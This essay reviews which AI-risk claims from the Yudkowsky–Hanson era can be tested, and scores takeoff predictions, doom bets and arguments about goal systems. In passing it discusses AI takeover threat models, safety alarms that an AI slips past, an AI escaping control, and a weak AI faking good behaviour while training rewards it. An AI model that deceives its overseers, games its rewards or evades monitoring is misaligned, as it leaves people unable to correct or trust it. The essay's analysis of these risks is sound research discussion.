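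Engineers later learned to go past the second threshold safely in one type of research reactor, the TRIGA, although they needed to understand the physics first. According to the IAEA text, operators deliberately make the reactor prompt critical in short pulses. They can do this because its special fuel damps the reaction as it heats up.

Nobody in 2008 had a multiplication factor for AI or knew how to measure one. The reactor example shows that a process can look tame until shortly before it becomes uncontrollable, but it doesn't show whether AI is such a process.

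### Karnofsky turns the argument round

If nobody can safely test a powerful AI, that includes one designed to be Friendly. This was the first of the main objections that Karnofsky raised in 2012, and he granted the Institute generous assumptions. He imagined that its researchers had built the AI and written a formal argument that its goals were Friendly. They believed the argument was airtight, and a hundred of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked it. He still thought that switching the AI on would have a more than 90% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as an unFriendly AI would cause.

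Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, comparing the problem to cryptography. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers sometimes proved that a scheme was secure and then discovered that the proof was wrong or used a faulty definition of "secure". Karnofsky thought the comparison understated the danger. The programmers might express their values correctly, but the values themselves might lead to disaster in a way nobody had expected. Or the AI might have good goals but a flawed model of the world, and the flaw might show only after the AI had greatly changed its surroundings.

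His intuition was that complex plans usually fail when they have no feedback loops. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this, and the 90% depends heavily on how reliable each part of the plan is. Suppose five things have to go right, and a mistake in any of them is fatal. If each has an independent 60% chance of being right, the plan fails about 92% of the time. If careful work raises each chance to 95%, it fails only about 23% of the time. Experience with untested software makes the first case look more realistic, but nobody had built anything like a Friendly AI, so there was no record of how reliable such work would be.

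Karnofsky's objection is awkward for the Institute because it uses the Institute's own premises. Its researchers had less reason to trust their theory the less they could learn from experiment. But the objection doesn't weaken the Institute's warning, because if even the most careful attempt would probably end in disaster, a careless one would be worse. Karnofsky hoped that people could run safe experiments with a different kind of AI, a tool that gives advice without acting on it.

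After reading a draft of the critique, Muehlhauser generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing by the Institute. He said he was working on both kinds. Karnofsky counted this candour in the Institute's favour. But Muehlhauser did not make clear whether he thought the complaint about feedback was correct, in which case better writing could not fix it.

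Muehlhauser followed this with a full reply on 10 July 2012, in which he defended the Institute as a good cause for donors. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* dealt with Karnofsky's alternative, tool AI. This was reasonable, because Karnofsky expected to get his feedback from that alternative. But even a complete refutation of tool AI would show only that Karnofsky had no safer plan to offer, and would leave the Institute's plan as untested as before.

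Yudkowsky had already given a more relevant answer in his 2008 chapter. He wrote that no general method can predict what an arbitrary computer program will do, but engineers build chips that multiply numbers reliably because they deliberately choose designs they can understand. Civil engineers need to design only one bridge that will hold thirty tons, and can add a safety margin, without having to predict the strength of every possible bridge. Similarly, a Friendly AI team could restrict itself to designs whose behaviour it could work out beforehand.

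This explains well how theory can partly replace testing. But civil engineers know how strong steel is because other people have tested it extensively, and they know what load a thirty-ton lorry puts on a structure. A Friendly AI team would have to find out what its materials were and what load they had to bear, with no earlier results to rely on.

The chapter also contains a warning that Karnofsky could have quoted. Yudkowsky wrote that not knowing how to build a Friendly AI isn't deadly in itself if you know you don't know. He wrote that the obvious path to catastrophe is mistakenly believing that your AI will be friendly. A formal argument that a hundred experts had approved might produce that mistaken belief.

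Whether the Institute's research would help depended on what people would do without it. Suppose a careless launch has a 99% chance of ending in disaster and a launch based on the best available theory has a 90% chance. If somebody will launch an AI anyway, using the theory raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. If the builders would otherwise have waited, the theory leads them to take a 90% risk of disaster. The Institute tended to assume the first situation, because it expected other people to build unFriendly AIs eventually. Karnofsky replied that anyone reckless enough to race for power probably wouldn't use a theory that slowed the project down.

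### The same argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares made the first try central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the future into the period before an AI could kill everyone and the period after. Engineers have to do all their testing and correcting in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second, on a more capable AI and under conditions they have never been able to reproduce. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this gap the central difficulty of the problem.

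The argument has changed less than the advice. In 2008 Yudkowsky concluded that somebody should work out the theory and build a Friendly AI first. By 2025 he and Soares wanted governments everywhere to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* explains the change by arguing that people are very far from understanding AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. Yudkowsky and Soares now reject the untested bet that Karnofsky objected to in 2012, for much the same reason.

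They also do not treat Fermi's theory as infallible. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, whose fuel contained two forms of lithium. They thought one form would be inert, but it wasn't, and the explosion was about three times as large as predicted. A similar surprise in 1942 might have left part of Chicago uninhabitable, but it would not have destroyed humanity, and physicists would have learned from it before trying again.

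One reader of the book asked about its story of a fictional AI called Sable. If Sable's new abilities are stronger versions of what existing AI models already do, why would studying those models not help people to contain it? The book answers with an analogy. An alarm trained to go off whenever somebody thinks about gods throwing lightning bolts might work for thoughts in both English and Spanish, then fail when the person starts to think about electricity and air pressure. Similarly, an AI that finds a better way to think about something might slip past an alarm without trying to.

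The example makes the second premise easier to believe, but it doesn't show how often such alarms would fail. (The start-up Mechanize complained more generally, in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, that the book relies on parables instead of evidence.) The example does suggest an experiment that researchers can run without risking the world. They can train an alarm on a weak AI, teach the AI a new way to solve the same problems, and see whether the alarm still works.

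### What people can test safely

There can be evidence about a danger even when no safe full test is possible, though people sometimes write as if there can't. Bostrom's 2002 paper contains two examples. Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They could not test this safely, but they could calculate how much energy the burning air would lose, and the result was reassuring. Other people have feared that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. The best evidence on that question comes from nature, where cosmic rays have been colliding at far higher energies for billions of years without any such result.

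AI had neither kind of evidence. As Yudkowsky pointed out, there was no confirmed theory from which to calculate the danger and no comparable natural event to study. The closest case, the evolution of human intelligence, happened only once. That left something like Fermi's method, which was to build small versions and measure whatever might help predict the large one.

Suppose that developers have made ten large jumps in AI ability, and that the same safety method has survived all of them. If they knew nothing else and each jump was like the others, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, would put the chance of failure at the next jump at one in twelve, or about 8%. That estimate is useful, but the risk is far too high if the next jump is the one that nobody can undo. The rule also assumes that the next jump is like the earlier ones, which the second premise denies, because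 an AI that is able to escape for the first time has a choice that none of its predecessors had.

Failures in weak systems are more informative than successes. If a method for giving an AI good goals fails in a program that can't hurt anyone, there is little reason to expect it to work in one that can. Small experiments could therefore expose many bad plans for Friendly AI, even if no number of them could prove that a plan was good.

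Wedrifid was right to tell Kruel that he couldn't have the full test. But Kruel could still have asked which of the Institute's claims about goals would show up in weaker programs, and how soon.

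## What the takeoff claims ruled out, and how those predictions stand

The Institute's claims about takeoff are easier to check than its claims about goals, because Yudkowsky wrote down some of the outcomes they ruled out. On 2 December 2008 he explained how a self-improving AI would take off, and the next day he listed several outcomes that should not happen if he was right. AI companies have since unintentionally tested parts of that list.

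### The growth equations

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky put his comparison with reinvested interest into equations. An investor who spends the interest has gained y = m·t after t years, where m is the yearly rate. If the investor reinvests it, dy/dt = m·y, so y grows exponentially, as y = e^(m·t).

He thought human progress was already roughly exponential, even though human brains stay the same. If the researchers were programs that also improved, he expected growth to change shape again. The table shows how growth depends on the strength of the feedback when ability starts at 1 and m is 0.1 a year.

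| Growth law | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effort: dy/dt = m | 1.50 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Weak feedback: dy/dt = m·√y | 1.56 | 2.1 | 4 |
| Reinvested gains: dy/dt = m·y | 1.65 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Stronger feedback: dy/dt = m·y² | 2.00 | 10 | infinite from year 10 |

After five years, the first three laws still give values within 10% of one another, so someone with slightly noisy measurements could not tell which law the data followed.

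Yudkowsky did not commit to any of these rows. He expected an AI's growth either to peter out or to go foom, because a gentle rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

One reader asked why Yudkowsky didn't estimate m. Reinvested gains always grow exponentially, but ability doubles every 35 years if m is 0.02 and every week if m is about 36, and no special value separates slow growth from fast. The reader was right, because you can't get from the equation to "weeks" or "decades" without measuring m, and Yudkowsky had no measurement.

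A later LessWrong discussion, *Why AI may not foom*, raised a limit that the table omits. If a program already runs at 25% of the best possible efficiency, its efficiency can double at most twice. One participant also called it "horrifically bad" to use schematic differential equations as if they meant something. Yudkowsky had accepted that there would be limits, but he thought they would not affect his forecast if they were far above the level of human brains.

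Yudkowsky had declined to predict the path of a takeoff in numbers, so a commenter called Phil asked how he could allow an hour or a day but rule out six months. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to the asteroid Apophis, saying that predicting its exact path is a different problem from estimating the size of the "keyhole" it must pass through to hit the Earth. The distinction is fair, but astronomers can turn the size of a keyhole into odds because they have tracked the asteroid and know how large their errors are. Yudkowsky had no such data. When he tried to measure his keyhole in computer steps a week later, the answer depended on the range of durations he started from.

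He was more definite about what would set off the explosion. He expected the real foom when an AI could do AI theory well enough to, for instance, rewrite the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A commenter replied that this might give people years or decades of warning. Another point in the thread was that humans would do all the work of improving AI until then, so AI would at first improve on a human timescale. Both remarks describe the years since 2008 quite well.

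A reader called luzr came closer still. He suspected that a working AI's code would be fairly small and already well optimised by people. Most of the "mind" would be a vast number of learned connections and coefficients, as in a neural network, which the AI would find as hard to understand as we find our own brains. It might still build a better successor, but it might not be able to improve itself. Today's large models are built much like this, and Yudkowsky's picture of an AI editing its own source code fits them poorly.

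### What should not happen

In his 3 December post, *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky described some paths that AI might take and then three that his analysis ruled out.

- A crude self-modifying AI raises itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human, then stops.
- Programmers push an AI that mostly doesn't modify itself up to human level and somewhat beyond. It never comes to understand its own workings, and just keeps getting smoothly more intelligent.
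- Many specialised AIs, none of them more capable overall than a person, trade knowledge and skills. They take off together with the whole economy, which grows exponentially as it does now, only faster.

The last was his guess at what Hanson expected, and he warned readers that he might have got Hanson wrong.

He also named an outcome that his claims allowed but that would "count as a hit against me to some degree". In that outcome, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that is very good at a number of tasks but can't do AI theory. They improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability. It can't suddenly take off by acquiring more hardware, because it already uses an enormous amount or makes poor use of any extra.

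This milder outcome was the only one of the four that people could observe before AI reached human level, and it has largely happened. From about 2018, companies trained larger and larger language models on more and more chips. By 2023, models such as GPT-4 could pass many exams written for people but could not carry out AI research by themselves. This outcome counts against Yudkowsky, who had called it less likely than the alternatives, but nobody can work out by how much because he didn't say how much less likely he thought it was.

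#### An AI that improves itself and stalls

The prediction that ruled out the first outcome remains untested, because nobody has built an AI that started out stupid and made itself intelligent. The Institute's website was asking for money to create a self-improving AI in 2006, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post that reviewed the debate and scored both men. In 2011 Yudkowsky jokingly called his employer the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosion".

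Whether AI is improving itself now depends on the definition. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing most of it. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so by that definition it has been improving itself for some time without a foom. But Yudkowsky ruled out such a wide definition in 2008. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, a new generation of chips might take nineteen months instead of eighteen. He thought better chips would speed up the engineers' work much more if the engineers themselves ran on computers, and present-day AI research is somewhere between those two cases.

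#### An AI that passes human level and keeps rising smoothly

The second outcome matters most and is still undecided. The best models of late 2026 outperform experts at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but still make mistakes that a careful assistant would not. They have improved very quickly, but over months and years, at several companies, and with people deciding what to train next. If progress continued this way until AI was clearly more capable than any person at everything, Yudkowsky's analysis would be wrong.

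The smoothness so far is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose AI takes over a share s of AI research and does it instantly. The remaining work takes 1 − s of the original time, so research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

| Share of the work AI does instantly | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Eliminating half the work of research only doubles the speed of progress, and most of the acceleration comes at the very end. People who expect a hard takeoff and people who don't should therefore predict much the same thing while humans or slow experiments still account for a fifth of the time. Their predictions differ after that. If AI did 99% of the research and progress were only three times as fast as before, it would be difficult to keep believing in a hard takeoff.

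Yudkowsky set no such threshold. He also gave no deadline, so a defender can always say that the AI does not yet understand its own workings and that the explosion will come when it does.

#### An economy of specialised AIs

Hanson's scenario, as Yudkowsky described it, combined several forecasts, and the record on them is mixed.

Yudkowsky's prediction about specialisation has held up well. He compared an AI that could do biology research and nothing else to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He thought a machine good enough to replace a person in one demanding job would have to be able to learn many others. The leading AI systems are general. The same model can write a program, translate a contract and explain a blood test.

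Yudkowsky's prediction that AI projects would struggle to share what they learned has held up badly. It was his main reason for expecting a single project to pull far ahead of the rest. In 2008 every AI project had its own design, and he saw no way for two of them to exchange what they had learned. He thought sharing would be hard even for two copies of one program. If both saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concepts of it, their thoughts would be "written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many different styles and then settle on one, after which sharing becomes easy.

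That is what happened. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out, nearly everyone now uses neural networks, very often transformers. Developers routinely adapt a network someone else trained to a new task. They can sometimes combine two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights, which would produce nonsense if the two versions represented information differently. An improvement to the transformer helps with speech, pictures and text.

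So the outcome these claims ruled out has not occurred, but the barrier that was supposed to prevent it is mostly gone. Improvements stay local today because the leading companies don't publish their best methods and keep some of their strongest models to themselves. Even so, several of them remain close in capability, and the best models anyone can download are only some months behind. This looks more like Hanson's world than like one brain in a basement, although a company whose AI suddenly began to improve much faster could stop sharing.

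### A mind on a desktop computer

On 2 December 2008, in a comment under a post by Hanson about manufacturing, Yudkowsky guessed that an ordinary desktop computer of the day, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's. He suspected that evolution had designed the brain rather badly, and that the brain must use very inefficient methods because its neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. He called the guess a "very rough eyeball estimate".

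Taken literally, the guess is only that some program exists, which is almost impossible to refute. But Yudkowsky also used it to forecast that progress in AI would come mostly from better algorithms, not from lots of hardware. That forecast is testable and has failed so far.

The boom in neural networks is usually dated to AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. Its makers wrote their code for graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network than before in about a week. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing power used in machine-learning projects then doubled every six months until 2020, which is sixteen doublings, or growth of about 65,000 times. That growth would have surprised anyone who had believed Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson had written in 2011 that AI succeeds when "hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously", which fairly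 describes what followed.

Yudkowsky's defenders point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and some arithmetic supports them. Meta's smallest LLaMA model of 2023 contained about seven billion numbers. Stored at half a byte each, they would take up 3.5 gigabytes and just about fit into the memory of a 2008 desktop with four gigabytes. The machine would have to read all of them for each word fragment it produced, so it might produce one or two fragments a second.

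By the usual rule of thumb, training the same model takes about six operations per number in the model for each fragment of text. With 7 billion numbers and a trillion fragments, that comes to 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations. A desktop doing 50 billion operations a second would take about 27,000 years.

Hardware from 2008 could have run, but not trained, a program that most people at the time would have found amazing, though it would have been less capable than a person. Yudkowsky later said that results now depend on huge amounts of computing because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", and not because of a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, and a future AI may find a way to train its successors with much less computing. But defending the claim that the program exists in this way means giving up the forecast about how people would build AI. During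 the debate, he did write that he couldn't rule out a large agency running its AI project on huge amounts of hardware from the start.

### Hanson by the same standard

Hanson's forecasts should be assessed the same way. The first five rows below follow the 2023 post's scoring, and the last two add points from the debate that the post did not score in this way.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far |
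|---|---|---|---|
| Will hand-written knowledge lead to AI? | No | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI software or copies of brains come first? | Software | Copies, by a little | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help its rivals? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
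| Will single systems do many kinds of demanding work? | Yes | Mostly specialised ones | Yudkowsky |
| Will one project take off alone? | Yes | No, the whole economy | Open |

The row on hand-written knowledge concerns Cyc, a project whose staff have spent decades typing facts about the world into a database that now holds about 25 million. Hanson admired it and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc might understand the word "four" but that nearly everything else in it was bogus. He argued that replacing all its English labels with random strings would leave very little real knowledge. No leading AI system has needed Cyc, and by 2011 Hanson had partly conceded.

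Hanson also expected AIs to be able to use Cyc long before ordinary human writing, and called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. These are probably his worst predictions. Developers make language models largely by feeding raw text into a transformer, and the approach has proved practical, although it also takes a good deal of further training.

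The pace he expected also looks too slow. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises him as expecting a gradual change like the agricultural or industrial revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. Only about four years after ChatGPT's release, AI was writing most of the code at the companies that make it.

#### Knowledge and insight

Another dispute has no simple verdict. Hanson thought that what AI needed most was "content", the knowledge that people have accumulated in books, skills and institutions. Yudkowsky thought that a good enough architecture could do without most of it. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky cited this as evidence for his view. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools to progress quickly without content.

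The 2023 post contrasts AlphaGo Zero with three later developments. DeepMind's StarCraft player needed human games to get started, and language models learn from a large fraction of everything people have written, but the third example, OpenAI's Dota 2 player, learned by playing against itself. Hanson seemed to be winning this argument in 2023. Since then, developers have made models much better by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned. The models still start with human writing, so for now Hanson deserves most of the credit.

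The other dispute is over how many new ideas it takes to get from a weak AI to a very powerful one. Yudkowsky said about ten, or perhaps only one or two really important ones. Hanson expected thousands of small improvements, as with cars and aeroplanes. The post favours Hanson, partly because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as better than its predecessor in a hundred little ways. But neither man said beforehand what would count as an insight, and readers disagreed about how to count. The number is small if the transformer is one insight and everything since then is refinement, but very large if each trick that makes training work is counted separately.

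*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Hanson slightly ahead overall and concludes that it's wise to distrust concepts that have not yet produced any good predictions. That seems right about sharing and computing power, where Hanson relied on ordinary economics and Yudkowsky on his own reading of human evolution. But Hanson was wrong about raw data and pace, which makes their records about even. The largest question, whether one project will pull far ahead of all the others, is still unsettled.

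### Why scorers disagree

Yudkowsky has claimed that events since the debate fit his views better than Hanson's. Others find it amazing that anyone could look at a decade of neural networks and think Hanson was vindicated. One person who credited Hanson for stressing computing power and data still admitted that Hanson doesn't come off great either, because of Cyc and his fondness for systems with many separate modules.

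In 2021, Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", a hint that simple, general architectures can do a great deal. He concluded that GPT-3 was even more general than he had argued. The 2023 post reports that a search of the 700-page debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not find this argument. The search did find the related claim that a human-level AI would be able to work in many fields, but that does not imply that its architecture would be simple.

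People also disagree about what counts as a good record. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2022 that readers should not trust Yudkowsky's risk estimates more than those of other established researchers, because he had made some dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked. He later narrowed his point about takeoff, saying that the arguments for a fast one had important gaps in the early and middle 2000s, so it was unreasonable to be very confident of it then. He did not mean that everyone now rejected the idea.

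One critic replied that pioneering work is very different from forecasting the weather, and that a mixed record is "the price of entry." Most people with spotless records, the critic argued, had never made a big claim. On this view, Yudkowsky deserves credit for pointing in the right direction early, and his exact probabilities hardly matter.

Yudkowsky deserves to be listened to because he was early and right that AI would matter enormously. But that does little to support his claim that it would take off within weeks inside one project. The scorers should be testing the takeoff claim.

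A reader of the 2023 post suggested that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true after the time for it has passed, it may have been astrology all along. The complaint fits words such as "insight", "architecture" and "content", which both men used freely and seldom defined. But it is too harsh on the debate as a whole, because Yudkowsky's forecast that AI systems would not be able to exchange what they had learned was definite enough to be judged wrong, as astrologers' predictions rarely are.

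### The attempt to tie takeoff to data

In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to strengthen the takeoff argument. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* organised it around one quantity, the returns on cognitive reinvestment. This is how much an AI gains by using its thinking to become better at thinking, and whether each round yields more or less than the last.

The report considered possible evidence on the gains from larger brains in evolution, from running a mind faster, and from adding people to a civilisation, as well as on how efficiently human society turns thought into progress. It also examined how much our own existence as observers biases the evidence from human evolution. If intelligent life is very rare, its ancestors may have been unusually lucky.

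The title of Yudkowsky's report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", reflects an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Lucas warned that a statistical pattern may break down when policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. Predicting a new policy's effects therefore requires a model of why people act as they do, or "microfoundations". Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to Moore's law and other technology trends, and looked for a theory of what caused them.

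He proposed writing down each such theory formally and stating how it was supposed to relate to history, so that, as he put it in the LessWrong summary *New report*, some possibilities "can allegedly be falsified". For example, suppose somebody proposes that intelligence rises by one step each time a brain becomes ten times as large. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a chimpanzee's is about four times the size of a macaque's. Since the base-10 logarithm of 4 is about 0.6, the theory implies that humans are as far above chimpanzees as chimpanzees are above macaques, 0.6 of a step in each case. Only humans have built cities and telescopes, which seems to count against the theory.

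The word "allegedly" is warranted because nobody has a scale for measuring those steps, and human brains may differ from chimpanzees' in organisation as well as size. Hanson raised much the same difficulty in 2008.

The report was still an advance on "AI go FOOM", because it replaced a yes-or-no question with a curve that somebody might measure, and sceptics could see where to attack it. Wallace had proposed a curve of his own in 2010, but the report separated several kinds of return, so evidence about one need not settle the others. However, it did not give a value for the returns below which Yudkowsky would give up on a hard takeoff. Its evidence was mostly about brains and societies, because no AI in 2013 could do useful AI research. Some AIs now can, so companies could measure how much a better model speeds up their research. That measurement would be much closer to the quantity Yudkowsky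 wanted than any evidence from the fossil record.

### The bets

To make a bet, both sides have to say what would count as losing. Yudkowsky has made ordinary bets, and he lost one of them, a $25 bet that the 2014 edition of a standard physics reference would contain no conclusive evidence of the Higgs boson.

In a bet about the end of the world, "the optimist prepays the pessimist," as Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. The optimist has to pay first because a pessimist who wins can't collect.

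Suppose the optimist pays X now and the pessimist owes Y after T years if the world survives. The pessimist could invest X at a real interest rate r, so on average the bet is worth taking for the pessimist if X(1 + r)^T is greater than Y times the probability of having to pay.

#### Ten dollars against a thousand

The bet that bears most directly on the Institute's warning dates from 2008. A commenter called Unknown wrote that it would be interesting to hear Yudkowsky's excuses when somebody built a superintelligent AI without paying any attention to Friendliness and the world didn't end. Yudkowsky offered to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened, in return for $10 immediately, and Unknown paid the $10.

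Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance he has to pay is 10/1,000, or 1%. If the bet takes forty years to settle and money earns 2% a year above inflation, $10 becomes about $22 and the break-even chance rises to 2.2%. Either way, he seems to have been extremely confident.

But the bet is weaker evidence of his view of careless AI than the odds suggest, because he pays only if someone builds such an AI carelessly and the world survives. If he had thought there was a one-in-ten chance of someone building one carelessly, he could have accepted the bet while giving the world almost a 10% chance of surviving it.

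The terms are also loose. Nobody defined "superintelligent", and the bet has no date. The words "without paying any attention" may be the worst problem, since every leading AI company employs people to work on making its models safe. If one of those companies built a superintelligence and everyone went on to live well, Yudkowsky could reasonably refuse to pay. Readers later disagreed about whether the bet implied that the world would end within a week of such an AI appearing, though its text contains no reference to a week.

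#### A hundred years and thirteen years

In 2012 a LessWrong member called MixedNuts paid Yudkowsky $100. In return, Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112 if the Earth still exists in its current form, most people have not moved their minds into computers, and disease, old age, work and natural birth all continue. He needs a return of only 0.7% a year after inflation to cover that. At 2%, the $100 would grow to about $724, so he should have accepted even if he was certain to lose. One reader called the bet a low-interest loan. It also hardly tests his fear of an unfriendly superintelligence, because he would win if a friendly one cured all diseases.

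The 2017 bet with Caplan is far better drafted. Caplan explained in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he paid $100 in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI without human-friendly goals had not ended the world before 1 January 2030. He wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world in the way they wanted. The agreement also covers what happens if either man dies or the government stops publishing a sensible price index.

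Caplan saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years. If Yudkowsky could earn 2%, his $100 would grow to about $129, and he would gain on average only if he thought the chance of doom by 2030 was above 35%. If he would otherwise have borrowed at 6%, the deal was worth taking even with no chance of doom. Yudkowsky also had an odd motive. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky insisted that the announcement mention his hope of using that record to save the world. The bet has just over three years to run.

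Hanson also has an unsettled bet with Joshua Fox on whether AIs will be copied human brains or new designs once machines with general intelligence have most of the world's computing power. The stake is $3,000, linked to the American stock market. Hanson expected copied brains, and on present evidence he seems likely to lose.

#### Bets as loans

Greg Colbourn, who also expects AI to end the world soon, has since made prepaid bets with Caplan and another sceptic. The second bet was for €10,000. A reader commenting on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* argued that Colbourn had made a mistake. He had agreed to pay back double, plus inflation, in less than four years, an interest rate of at least 19% a year above inflation. The reader thought Colbourn could have borrowed the same amount and repaid about €15,000 after four years, or roughly 11% a year.

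The objection applies to every bet of this kind. A bank can't collect after the end of the world either, so an ordinary loan gives a pessimist the same advantage as a prepaid bet. The pessimist should choose whichever is cheaper, so accepting the bet is good evidence of a belief in doom only when the pessimist has no cheaper way to borrow.

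## What the claims about goal systems predicted before advanced AI

None of those bets depended on how an AI would behave before it became dangerous. The Institute's claims about goals had some implications for weaker programs, but its writers seldom stated them. Critics who wanted something to check in the meantime had to work out the implications themselves.

### Three claims about goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the most careful version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple program may have no room for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, and Bostrom noted that it doesn't imply that programmers could easily give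 a superintelligent AI a goal of their choice.

The thesis therefore predicts nothing about any particular AI, weak or powerful. The Institute used it to argue against a more comforting prediction from the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who had suggested that machines might be more moral than people, partly because criminals tend to have lower IQs. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) answered that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ or with whatever makes clever humans commit fewer crimes. Hall's suggestion is easier to test than the thesis, since evidence that cleverer AIs behaved no better than stupid ones would count against it.

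The Institute also claimed that simple training signals, the scores developers use to tell a program how well it has done, miss part of what people value. This implies that even weak AIs will sometimes find ways to score well that their developers didn't want. Powerful AIs should do the same, with many more ways to choose from.

Bostrom thought that the claim about convergent instrumental goals, such as surviving and gaining resources, would predict behaviour better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice that such goals would help. That makes sense, but it also means the claim is least useful for predicting the behaviour of the AIs that are safest to test.

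### The smiling faces

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a bad training signal came from a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using that recognition to reward more intelligent machines. In his chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky (2008) asked whether a superintelligent machine rewarded this way would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces.

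Hibbard, who had seen a draft, was indignant. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human that would certainly not mistake a tiny picture for a happy person. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for training by reward, with one particular algorithm.

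Yudkowsky explained in *Magical Categories*, a post of August 2008, that examples never settle where a category ends. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images, and 2 to the power of *that* number of ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. If objects differ in only three yes-or-no features, there are eight kinds of object and 256 ways to sort them into two groups. Labelling five of the eight kinds still leaves eight of those ways open. Which one a program picks depends on how it generalises, and it may not generalise as its teacher would.

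He illustrated this with a story about the US Army, which he warned might not be true. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photos with tanks and 50 without. The network then sorted another 100 photos correctly, but when the Pentagon tested it on different photos, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

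The smiling-faces example combines two predictions, and only one requires a superintelligence to test. The other, about ordinary programs, is that a learned smile detector will accept things no person would count as a smile, and that a program searching for high scores will find them. Anyone can test this safely. In 2014 the computer scientists Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran a very similar test on a leading image classifier. Their program searched for images that scored highly and produced ones that looked to people like static or wavy stripes. The classifier was over 99% confident that these were robins, guitars and other familiar things.

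The prediction about superintelligence is that the failure stays hidden until it is catastrophic. In an email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that a young AI can't cover the galaxy with tiny faces, so nobody corrects it for doing so. While it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, it seems to work perfectly. By the time it can make the faces, it is too late for the programmers to correct it by frowning. If they smiled at the AI a thousand times a day for ten years, it would get 3.65 million smiles, whereas one gram of carbon is enough for about 50 million billion tiny faces if each takes a million atoms.

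No test on a weak AI could confirm this part of the story, because the AI in the story is expected to behave well at that stage. A reader of *Magical Categories* added that a weak AI would also have a strong motive to fake good behaviour, as the Institute warned elsewhere, because it could gain so many smiles later.

Hibbard was largely right about recognition. Present-day AI models can easily tell a drawing of a smiling face from a happy person and explain why nobody would want a galaxy full of the drawings. This counts against a claim Yudkowsky made in 2008, that the real problem was communicating categories such as "good", because no training data could fully mark out their limits. Models trained on vast amounts of human writing have learned much of what people mean by "good", even in cases that nobody labelled.

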